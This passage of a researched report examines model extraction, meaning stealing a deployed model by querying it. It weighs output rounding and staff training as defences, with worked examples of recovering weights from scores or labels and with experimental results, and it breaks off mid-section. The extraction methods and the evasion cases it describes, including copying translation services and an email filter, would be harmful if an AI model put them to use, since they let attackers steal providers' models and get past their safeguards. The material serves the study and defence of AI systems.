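# Restricting model outputs and training people as defences against model extraction

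## What a deployed model reveals and how it can be copied

Model extraction means copying a deployed AI model, in whole or in part, by sending it queries and learning from its answers. Companies that train large models usually keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) on their own servers and sell access through a web page or an API, which lets a customer's program send requests and receive replies. But every reply is a sample of the model's behaviour, and with enough samples an outsider can train a second model to behave in much the same way without access to the weights. The deployed model is called the target model, and the attacker's imitation is called the copy. Other names for model extraction include model stealing and model theft. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has issued a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning, partly to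 give the field a common language.

Two defences come up often in advice to companies. Output restriction means withholding, rounding or truncating what the model returns to outsiders through its interface. For example, a company might hide confidence scores or the model's reasoning. Security awareness training uses courses, simulated attacks or reminders to teach staff or users to recognise and report attacks. It aims to change what employees do with the passwords, files and settings in their charge.

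### What an interface can return

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion is the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit for class i and p_i is the confidence score for that class. Suppose an invented classifier with four classes receives a photograph of a cat. Its owner could return the result in any of these forms, from least revealing to most:

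| Form of output | Answer for one photograph |
|---|---|
| Label only | cat |
| Top two classes, in order | cat, lynx |
| Confidence scores | cat 0.721, lynx 0.217, fox 0.040, dog 0.022 |
| Logits | cat 4.1, lynx 2.9, fox 1.2, dog 0.6 |

An interface that returns only the first row gives label-only access, so the attacker learns just which class scored highest. The second row also reveals the runner-up, and the third reveals how far behind it was. Logits add little to precise scores. The logarithm of the ratio between two scores equals the difference between their logits (the logarithm of 0.721/0.217 is 1.2, which is 4.1 minus 2.9), so precise scores reveal everything in the logits except a constant common to all of them. A provider that hides logits but publishes scores to six decimal places therefore hides almost nothing. Rounding the scores hides more. To one decimal place they become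 0.7, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.0, and the difference between fox and dog disappears.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeat this process for each token they generate. At each step, they compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, convert the logits to probabilities and pick one token. Some interfaces return the log-probability of the chosen token, which is the logarithm of its probability, and sometimes those of a few other likely tokens. Others return only the generated text.

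Text-only access to a language model resembles label-only access to a classifier, but each response can carry far more information. A label for one of 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry up to about 8,300 bits, although real text carries much less because it is predictable. The provider cannot withhold the text because it is what customers pay for.

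Many recent language models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A provider can show the full trace, show a summary of it, or hide it. The trace need not contain any probabilities, so it is hard to compare directly with logits, but a full trace gives someone training a copy the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself.

Output perturbation is a more aggressive defence than output restriction. The provider alters the scores it returns, aiming to spoil any copy trained on them. This gives customers some false information, whereas restriction only gives them less information.

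### Working copies and recovered parameters

Most extraction aims to produce a working copy of a model. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the attack catalogue of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes how an attacker queries the target repeatedly, gathers its answers into a dataset, and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. Because the training happens offline, the owner has nothing left to observe once the queries end. This training is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Distilling somebody else's model without permission is extraction, but developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

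The other aim is to recover some or all of the target's parameters. An attacker who knows the model's mathematical form can treat each returned score as an equation in the unknown weights and solve for them.

A copy can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity, depending on what the attacker wants from it. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, including where the target is wrong. Suppose a target labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. If a copy also labels 90 correctly but makes its ten errors on different images, the two models disagree on 20 images, so the copy has 90% accuracy and 80% fidelity. A second copy that repeats every answer the target gave, including the mistakes, also has 90% accuracy but has 100% fidelity.

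A competitor who wants a cheap product needs the copied model to be accurate. RAND's *Model Extraction*, part of the US research organisation's guide to AI security, lists imitation products and resale of the intellectual property among the motives for extraction. MITRE adds the wish to stop paying for each query.

Fidelity matters more to someone who plans to attack the target itself. RAND describes the copy as a safe "training range" where attackers can look for weaknesses before they touch the original. *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, a free guide to securing AI systems from the volunteer-run software-security foundation OWASP, explains that the copy is attractive because it lacks the original's rate limits, access controls and detection systems. The main use OWASP has in mind is evasion, which means altering an input slightly so that the model misjudges it. OWASP thinks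 a copy made this way is typically not detailed enough for most other attacks. It also notes a motive that Anthropic alleged in February 2026, which is to copy a competitor's model without its protections against harmful content.

Researchers have copied live products well enough to use the copies in attacks on the originals. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems that contains the extraction entry, includes a case in which a group at UC Berkeley queried Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate and built a copy that translated nearly as well as the production systems. They used it to devise inputs that made Google's and Systran's public sites flip chosen words, produce vulgar output or drop sentences. In another case, researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter, studied it, and used what they learned to write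 malicious emails that the real filter let through. Both were research exercises, not crimes.

The query budget limits these attacks. This is the number of queries an attacker can make, given their money, time and risk of discovery. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries against an interface that allows each account one query a minute. With one account the attack takes about a week (167 hours), and with twenty it takes a little over eight hours. MITRE therefore tells defenders to watch for requests spread over many users, account rotation and stolen credentials.

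Output restriction is supposed to work by raising the budget an attacker needs. If each answer contains less information, the attacker needs more answers to make the same copy, and eventually the copy costs more than it is worth. Whether this happens depends on how useful the missing information was and on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that he knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. For instance, an attacker who no longer receives scores may send many slightly different versions of one input and note where the label changes. If a company publishes the format of its answers in its documentation, attackers can learn what has been restricted, so a defence that works only against non-adaptive attackers would be of little use.

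### The routes by which a model is lost

An attacker can copy a model by querying its public interface. Three other methods do not depend on the interface, and two of them can produce an exact copy.

The most direct way to copy a model is for an intruder or an employee with legitimate access to steal its weights. OWASP treats this separately from extraction, as a leak during development or at runtime. Someone who has the weights doesn't need the deployed model to return confidence scores, because they can compute the scores themselves.

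Stolen credentials are a second route, and how useful they are depends on what they give access to. A customer's API key lets the thief send queries in the customer's name and at the customer's expense. An engineer's key may give access to the storage that holds the model's weights. MITRE describes several exposures of the second kind. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI had misconfigured its source-code repository so that anyone could register an account, and an outside researcher found production credentials and cloud-storage keys inside. In another case, researchers found computing clusters open to the internet whose software let anyone submit jobs without authorisation. The clusters were running companies' production workloads and held unsecured SSH keys, cloud keys, and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts.

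A third case is closer to what awareness training is meant to prevent. An attacker publishes a notebook (a shareable document containing runnable code) with malicious code hidden in it. A victim opens it in Google Colab and connects a personal Google Drive. A pop-up warns that the code will be able to read and change the files there. The attack works only if the victim accepts, after which the code searches the drive for saved model files and sends them out.

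Conversation logs are the remaining route. OWASP points out that an attacker can harvest a model's inputs and outputs from logs, or intercept them in transit, instead of generating them. A log of real use is a ready-made training set, and stealing it requires no queries, so rate limits don't apply. This risk conflicts with advice from OWASP and MITRE, which both recommend logging inputs and outputs to detect attacks. For AI agents, MITRE also recommends logging the intermediate steps. A provider that hides reasoning traces from customers but logs them in full still risks their theft, because output restrictions don't protect the logs.

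The two defences therefore cover different ground:

| Route | Output restriction | Staff training |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public interface | Can raise the number of queries a copy needs | Does not stop the outsider |
| Theft of weights | No effect | May help staff refuse an intruder's tricks or report a colleague; weak against a determined insider |
| Stolen credentials | Limits what a stolen API key yields; no effect once a key opens the weights | May reduce phishing and careless handling of keys |
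| Conversation logs | Helps only if the logs hold no more than customers saw | May reduce careless storage and sharing |

General advice tends to be unclear about the top right-hand cell. Someone who opens an account, pays the bill and sends 100,000 questions has deceived no employee, so a workforce with perfect scores on every phishing test would not slow them down. Training can help only indirectly, through the engineers who decide what the interface returns and the analysts who investigate unusual traffic. OWASP warns that heavy, wide-ranging use always needs further investigation, since it may be innocent. But teaching an analyst to read query patterns requires specialised training, which is very different from a yearly course on suspicious links.

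### What the security catalogues recommend

MITRE lists output restriction as a separate mitigation. In an earlier edition of ATLAS, it called this "Passive ML Output Obfuscation" and reasoned that lower-fidelity outputs can reduce an adversary's ability to extract information about the model and to optimise attacks on it. The July 2026 release uses the name "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" and advises defenders to "reduce the fidelity and amount of information returned by predictive AI inference endpoints". MITRE tells defenders to return only what the application requires, and suggests withholding or coarsening confidence scores, logits, class rankings, labels, embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an input) and other metadata.

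The new name limits this mitigation to predictive AI, meaning classifiers and similar systems. It no longer covers the token probabilities or reasoning traces of language models, the focus of most recent concern. MITRE suggests four measures against extraction: showing fewer results, using less specific classes, reducing numerical precision, and randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over noisy versions of the input. It repeats these suggestions word for word for four other attacks, including attempts to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. A measure could work well against one of these attacks and poorly against another, but readers can't tell this from the catalogue.

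MITRE's current training advice is to educate developers about supply-chain risks and malicious AI artifacts, and to teach users to identify deepfakes and phishing. The earlier edition instead covered "secure coding practices and ML vulnerabilities". That edition linked user training to two attack techniques and output obfuscation to six others. It linked query limits to all six of the output obfuscation techniques. MITRE's user training entry corresponds to one in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. PromptRiskDB's *User Training* reproduces the ATT&CK text, which recommends periodic refresher courses, case studies of recent attacks and clear procedures for reporting. This is sensible advice about people who receive deceptive messages, but it has no bearing on a customer who uses a script to query a model and copy it.

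MITRE cites no evidence for either mitigation or for query limits. Their reference lists are empty, although the catalogue's entry on guardrails for generative AI has four references. RAND's entry on extraction cites no sources either. In it, RAND rates the difficulty of the attack "Low-Moderate" and the consequences "High", and lists access controls and query limits as safeguards, but not output restriction or training.

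OWASP gives the fullest account. In its control "Obscure confidence", it asks providers to round scores, replace them with coarse ranges or remove them, and it names extraction among the attacks this should make "harder, slower, and less reliable". It makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where the user needs to know how confident the model is, but providers should still show only the minimum necessary. Oddly, OWASP omits this control from its specific list for extraction, which contains monitoring, rate limits, access control, two kinds of input screening and watermarking (a hidden marker for proving ownership after a theft). That list doesn't name education either. The contents list in a copy distributed by EXIN shows a control named "SEC EDUCATE" among the general governance measures, which the extraction list includes only through a blanket reference.

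OWASP cites no experiment showing that obscuring confidence protects a model, and it notes that ISO/IEC standards do not yet cover the measure. It acknowledges that attackers can still estimate confidence by varying an input slightly and watching the output, and that the benefit depends heavily on the model's architecture, training method and data. OWASP says the reduction in risk "should be validated through testing and evaluation, rather than assumed".

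## What theory says an attacker can compute from scores and from labels

The usual argument for restricting outputs is that confidence scores make extraction easy. For the simplest classifiers, school algebra is enough to check this and to work out how much harder extraction becomes when the provider rounds or removes the scores. Neural networks require more advanced mathematics, and for a long time researchers thought that removing the scores would prevent exact copying of these models.

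### Solving for the parameters of a logistic regression

Logistic regression is a classifier for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and w·x is shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. The confidence score for "yes" is p. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who sees p can reverse the last step:

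ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can compute the log-odds from the reply. The log-odds equal w·x + b, and the attacker chose x, so each reply gives one linear equation in the unknowns w and b. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries recover it completely, as long as no equation follows from the others. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in a single batch.

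An attacker can recover a model with two inputs, weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, from three queries. The query (0, 0) returns 0.6225, whose log-odds are 0.50, and this is b. The query (1, 0) returns 0.9241, whose log-odds are 2.50. This equals w₁ + b, so w₁ is 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.3775, whose log-odds are −0.50. This equals w₂ + b, so w₂ is −1.

If the provider rounds the scores, the same three queries give a slightly wrong answer:

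| Scores returned | Scores the attacker sees | Recovered w | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimals | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | (2.00, −1.00) | 0.50 |
| Two decimals | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | (1.95, −0.98) | 0.49 |
| One decimal | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | (1.79, −0.81) | 0.41 |

Rounding to one decimal puts the weights off by 10% and 19% but barely moves the line where the answer changes from yes to no. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the copy in the last row gives the same label as the target at about 98.5% of points.

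An adaptive attacker can remove most of the remaining error. The rounded score changes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true score passes 0.65, and from 0.7 to 0.8 where it passes 0.75. The log-odds of those two true scores are 0.619 and 1.099. The attacker varies the first input, keeps the second at zero, and finds the changes at about 0.060 and 0.299. Dividing the difference in log-odds (0.480) by the distance between the changes (0.240) gives 2.00, the true weight. Finding each change takes about ten queries, so rounding slows the attack without making the copy much worse.

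An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute log-odds but can still search for the boundary, where w·x + b = 0. Suppose the second input stays at zero. The model answers "no" at x₁ = −1 and "yes" at x₁ = 1, so the boundary lies in between. The attacker can find it by bisection, querying the midpoint, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Ten queries shrink the interval from length 2 to 2/1,024, or about 0.002, and locate the boundary at −0.25. Ten more on the other axis locate it at 0.5. The attacker therefore needs about 20 queries, compared with three when the model returns scores.

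The two boundary points show that w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b, and the "yes" at (0, 0) shows that b is positive. The labels can't determine the value of b. Weights of (2, −1) with b = 0.5 produce exactly the same labels as weights of (4, −2) with b = 1, although the first model gives the input (1, 0) a score of 0.92 and the second gives it 0.99. Removing the scores therefore permanently hides the scale of the weights and b from an attacker. The attacker doesn't need that scale to copy the model's decisions, but does need it to reproduce the model's probabilities, for example to price loans.

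An attacker needs modestly more queries to work from labels than from scores. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, whereas a score with four decimals can carry about 13. But each further bisection halves the error, so ten more queries per axis make the boundary points about a thousand times more precise. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the number of digits the attacker wants, and neither makes the attack impractical for a model of this kind.

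### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on two commercial services, Amazon's machine-learning service and BigML, which trained models on customers' data and answered queries for a fee. They used the services' live interfaces but attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. Amazon reported scores to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places.

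Copying a logistic regression on Amazon that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying a two-class model trained on census records took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. The second model needed more queries because Amazon sorted each numerical input into bins before applying the weights, so the attackers had to find the edges of the bins by watching where the score changed. Both copies agreed with their targets on every input tested.

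BigML let its customers charge for access to decision trees, which can't be extracted by solving equations. A tree tests an input's features in sequence until it reaches a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score. The attackers therefore used the score to identify the leaf. They changed one feature at a time and noted when the score changed, which let them reconstruct the tests. They copied a tree with 26 leaves exactly in 1,150 queries and one with 193 leaves in 4,013. They also exploited the fact that BigML answered queries with some features missing. In a local simulation, a tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 queries to copy without such incomplete queries and 29,609 with them, so what an interface accepts can matter as much as what it returns.

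They then tested rounding and label-only access on local models. For logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels. Rounding did not affect the attack on trees that predict a number, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf. For two of the six classification trees, the attack worked as well at three decimals as at five. For the other four, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. These results support OWASP's warning that the benefit of obscuring confidence depends on the model.

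Label-only access raised the cost much more, as these average query counts show:

| Target | With confidence scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (exact copy) | 827 (over 99% agreement), or about 2,050 using bisection |
| Logistic regression with several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (99.2% agreement) |

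The 827 queries come from a method that Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining. The attacker trains a rough copy, queries the target on the inputs the copy is least certain about, and trains again. This doesn't require solving equations, and it works even when the service transforms the inputs first, which makes simple bisection fail.

Even with a hundredfold increase in queries, an attack can be inexpensive. The handwritten-digit model needed 65,000 labels, which would have cost $6.50 at Amazon's rate instead of 7 cents. That might deter someone who wants to avoid paying for a few thousand predictions, but it would hardly deter a fraudster who wants to study a bank's fraud detector. For neural networks, the paper leaves open whether a larger attack using only labels would be cheaper than paying for the service.

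The neural networks in this test were tiny, averaging about 1,080 parameters, and the attackers simply trained a copy on the labels they received. So the last row of the table reflects the methods of 2016 at least as much as any property of labels.

### Exact recovery of neural networks from raw outputs

Researchers later asked whether an attacker could recover a neural network's exact parameters, or at least a set that gives the same output for every input. Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The input space therefore divides into regions according to which neurons are on. Within each region, the network's output is a linear function of the input, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off.

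Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built an attack that uses these switching places, which they call critical points. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) and the network multiplies the result by 3. The neuron adds (6, −3) to the slope of the output while it is on and nothing while it is off. An attacker who receives raw outputs can move the input along a line, find where the slope changes, and subtract the slope on one side from the slope on the other. The result is (6, −3) or (−6, 3), depending on the direction of travel. Either way, the attacker learns that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1.

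The attacker doesn't need the absolute size of a neuron's weights, because doubling the weights and bias and halving the multiplier applied to the neuron's output leaves the network's output unchanged. But the weights' overall sign matters, because it determines on which side of its boundary the neuron is active. Once the attacker knows all the neurons in a layer, they can compute that layer's output and repeat the procedure on the next one.

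Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour. They used about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. To find the overall sign of each neuron's weights, the attacker generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, so each extra neuron doubled the work. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with measurements whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of neurons. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, finding the signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

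These attacks compare outputs that differ only in their last few digits, so they need raw outputs in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives about 16 significant digits. Rounding should therefore stop them. Three MIT students, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested this in a course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, by running the 2020 attack against small networks. The attack succeeded in eight of nine trials at full precision, but failed in all nine when they rounded the outputs to steps of about 0.0000000005, which changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion.

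They then adapted the attack to measure slopes over the longest distance it could cover without crossing a critical point, so that rounding errors became small by comparison. On networks with 10 or 20 hidden neurons, this version succeeded in all six trials when the rounding step was about 0.000002, in five at 0.000008 and in one at 0.00003. It failed at every coarser setting.

Rounding to four decimals would have stopped the adapted attack on those networks, and no customer would have noticed the difference. However, the students also report a preliminary success on a network with two hidden layers and rounding steps as coarse as 0.008. They counted an extraction as useful if the copy's average error was below 50% of the average output, a very loose standard. The experiment is good evidence that a defence can look perfect until someone adapts the attack to it, but only weak evidence about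 how many decimals are safe.

### Exact recovery from labels alone

An attacker who receives a classifier's rounded scores can usually still tell which class scored highest, and can then run an attack that needs only labels. Rounding that leaves the top class identifiable therefore can't make extraction harder than returning only labels would, however few decimals it keeps. The important question is whether labels alone are enough to extract the model.

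Researchers working with raw outputs had regarded label-only access as a defence against exact recovery. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack to overcome this defence, on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. But Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues note in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) that none of these networks had more than four hidden neurons, and that the computing time grew exponentially.

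Their own attack works by studying the shape of the boundary between two classes. Inside each linear region of a ReLU network the boundary is flat, and it bends only where it meets a place at which some neuron switches. The attacker can find those bends without ever seeing a score:

1. Find two inputs with different labels, say "dog" and "car", and bisect between them to reach the boundary.
2. Move along the boundary in a straight line, checking the labels on either side, until the line no longer follows it. The boundary has bent there, so a neuron has switched.
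3. Use more bisections to measure the direction of the boundary before and after the bend. The two flat pieces meet in an edge, and this edge lies in the surface on which the neuron switches.
4. Find another edge that belongs to the same neuron. One edge leaves the surface free to swing, like a door on its hinge, and the other fixes it. The position of the surface gives the neuron's weights, up to scale and sign.
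5. Work out the sign by measuring how far the boundary runs before it bends again. The distance is typically shorter on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron then adds to the changes in later layers.

As before, the attacker goes through the network layer by layer. The sign test can give the wrong answer at any single bend, so the attack repeats it at many bends of the same neuron.

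Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, using a standard multi-core server with a graphics processor. The earlier label-only attack would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps on the same network, more than any computer could perform. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore, in principle, recover a ReLU network's parameters, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its labels.

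The attack fails if a neuron has no effect on the boundary. Carlini and colleagues consider such failures unlikely in normally trained networks, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a related problem that looks more serious. The attack can locate a neuron only if some queries turn the neuron on and others turn it off. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on two standard datasets of small images and found neurons that almost never switched. The chance of switching fell exponentially in the deeper layers. An attack limited to a million queries will probably miss a neuron that switches off less than once in a million random inputs.

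Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, because it contributes nothing. But a neuron that is always on feeds every later layer, so missing it introduces errors that can stop the attack. The number of queries for the 2024 attack may therefore grow very rapidly with depth after all. Ito and colleagues also show how an attacker can partly fix this, by inferring the missing neurons from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy can be wrong only where one of those neurons changes state, which hardly ever happens. Their objection weakens the claim that exact recovery is always efficient, but it gives a provider little protection, because the copy is wrong only once in many millions of inputs.

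Work in 2026 has mostly helped attackers. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude with a more efficient way to decide which bends belong to the same neuron. Its tests cover fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address the case where the attacker does not already know the network's layout.

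In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude from the rounding and label-only attacks that limiting output precision alone does not generally prevent exact recovery. They also broke TraintoDefend, a defence that had withstood existing attacks for 48 hours. It trains neurons to have similar weights so that attackers confuse them. With a better rule for telling the neurons apart, they recovered the weights of every neuron in the protected layer, up to scale and sign, in all six networks they tried.

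### How far the theory reaches

These attacks rely on conditions that commercial services seldom meet, so they don't show that anyone could recover a large commercial model in the same way. Bisection requires inputs that the attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. A service that accepts ordinary photographs allows only 256 levels for each colour value of a pixel, and a language model accepts only whole tokens, so an attacker can't locate a boundary to ten decimal places in either case.

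The 2020 and 2024 attacks also assume that the model computes with high precision, but many deployed networks use 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of reading weights from a chip's power consumption, rules out the query-based attacks for its own convolutional networks for this reason, and because those networks are larger and have a different structure. The protection from low precision is unplanned and does not depend on what the interface returns.

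Most large language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their slopes do not change abruptly at critical points. Carlini and colleagues called ReLU the only assumption in their 2020 attack that they could not drop. Later work covers other functions, such as *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which deals with units that scale down negative values instead of setting them to zero. The slope of those units still changes abruptly, so this is a small step towards attacking the networks inside chatbots.

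The largest of these networks had about 1.2 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. If the ratio of 30 queries per parameter held at that scale, which nobody has shown, extracting a model with 100 billion parameters would take 3 trillion queries, even with perfect raw outputs. Depth is also an obstacle. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to a network's gradients and internal values, but in their largest test it still recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. Researchers have so far recovered no more than the last layer of a commercial language model.

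For small models, theory shows that restricting outputs to labels makes the attacker send more queries and permanently hides some information, such as the scale of a logistic regression's weights, but the labels can still be enough to copy the model's decisions exactly. For large modern models, it gives no useful estimate of how many more queries the attacker needs. The theorems here also don't cover the more common aim of making a copy that is nearly as good as the target. Experiments have to measure how many queries that takes and how much accuracy the copy loses when it learns from labels instead of scores.

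## Experiments on withholding or rounding a classifier's scores

Nearly all experiments on withholding or rounding scores follow the same plan. A researcher trains a target classifier, sends it a fixed number of images, and trains a copy on the answers. The researcher then repeats the attack with another form of output (all the scores, the top few, rounded scores or labels alone), ideally changing nothing else, and compares the copies' accuracy and fidelity on fresh test images. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still follows this plan, and divides each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for testing.

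The form of the target's answer changes what the copy learns from each image. The target scored the earlier photograph of a cat as cat 0.721, lynx 0.217, fox 0.040 and dog 0.022. Suppose a half-trained copy gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the same classes. Training usually moves each of the copy's logits in proportion to the target's score minus the copy's score. A bare label counts as a score of 1 for cat and 0 for everything else.

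| Answer | cat | lynx | fox | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | +0.121 | +0.017 | −0.060 | −0.078 |
| Label only | +0.400 | −0.200 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

Training on the label lowers the copy's score for lynx, although the target's score for lynx is slightly higher than the copy's. Other photographs, which the target labels as lynx, will raise the copy's score again. A copy trained on labels can therefore end up with much the same scores, but it usually needs more photographs.

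### Early tests of truncated and rounded scores

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) introduced an attack that later researchers have used as a benchmark. The attacker knows nothing about the target's design or training data and sends it photographs from another source. The attack produced good copies even when their architecture differed from the target's. A reasonable imitation of a popular commercial image-analysis service cost as little as $30.

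Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tested truncation on a much larger target, a 193-million-parameter network trained on a billion Instagram images. It sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million pictures. The attacker sent either a tenth of that collection or all of it, and received either all 1,000 scores for each picture or just the top five. These are the results for the larger of two copies, whose answer counts as correct if the right class is among its five highest-scoring classes.

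| What the copy learned from | Accuracy / fidelity, 130,000 images | Accuracy / fidelity, 1.3 million images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels, without the target | 83.5% / 85.0% | 93.7% / 95.1% |
| All 1,000 scores | 84.8% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 96.2% |
| Top five scores | 85.0% / 86.7% | 94.2% / 95.9% |

Hiding 995 of the 1,000 scores made almost no difference. In the first row, a copy trained on plain, correct labels came within about 1.5 points of one trained on the target's scores. Jagielski and colleagues did not test a target that returns only labels, and they left attackers who adapt to a defence to future work.

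They also reduced the number of queries needed by using semi-supervised learning, which trains the copy on a few images that the target has scored and many more whose labels the copy guesses. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. With 250 queries the copy reached 88.0% accuracy, whereas ordinary training reached 53.4% with 250 queries and 86.5% with 4,000. The attacker had the target's own training images, without their labels, which is a generous assumption. Still, the better training method needed only a sixteenth as many queries to slightly exceed the accuracy of ordinary training, which could offset much of the effect of restricting outputs.

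Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, gave the attacker no pictures at all. Their attack starts with random noise, asks the target to score it, and trains a rough copy. It then adjusts the noise until the copy gives chosen scores, sends the result to the target, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. The images look meaningless to people, but the copies trained on them work. Yuan and colleagues tested two restrictions, on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST):

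| Dataset | Copy's accuracy, all scores | Scores rounded to two decimals | Top class and its score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| MNIST | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| KMNIST | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Yuan and colleagues report that showing only the top class lowered the copy's best accuracy by 2.86% on average and was effective only on CIFAR-10. The average is misleading because it combines a fall of 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on SVHN with gains on the two easier datasets. Rounding also appeared to improve the MNIST copy by nearly 5 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty from rounding sometimes helps training, but chance differences between training runs could also explain the gain, so a change of a few points in this table is weak evidence of an effect.

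The attacker in the last column still saw the winning class's score, so this was not label-only access. Rounding scores to whole numbers comes closer to label-only access, because the target then returns only zeros and ones. With that rounding, the copies still exceeded 80% accuracy on the digits and the Japanese characters.

The attacks used very large numbers of queries. The one on CIFAR-10 took about 750 million, or 15,000 for every picture in the target's training set, and would have cost $187,500 at Amazon's prices. Yuan and colleagues consider this cheap compared with hiring experts and collecting data, but a provider would be very likely to notice so many queries.

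### The same attacks with scores and with labels

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, designed an attack for label-only access. A generator network produces images, the target labels them, and the copy learns from the labels. The attacker can't see how the target's scores respond to small changes in an image, so the generator uses the copy's responses instead. The attack also rewards the generator for producing images of every class equally, because the copy can't learn a class whose label the target rarely returns.

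The target was 95.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. When the generator started from computer-drawn triangles, circles and rectangles, the copy reached 84.5% when trained on labels and 91.2% when trained on scores. When it started from real photographs of unrelated objects, the figures were 92.1% and 94.0%. Real photographs cut the advantage of scores from almost 7 points to about 2. The comparison is not quite fair, since the attacker had 8 million queries for labels and 20 million for scores. However, Sanyal and colleagues found that label-trained copies stopped improving at about 8 million queries in a test on a smaller network. An earlier label-only attack had needed 4 billion queries.

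In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing in Hard Label Setting*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) introduced a generator designed to produce images near the boundaries between classes. They argued that earlier generators produced too many images that the copy already classified confidently.

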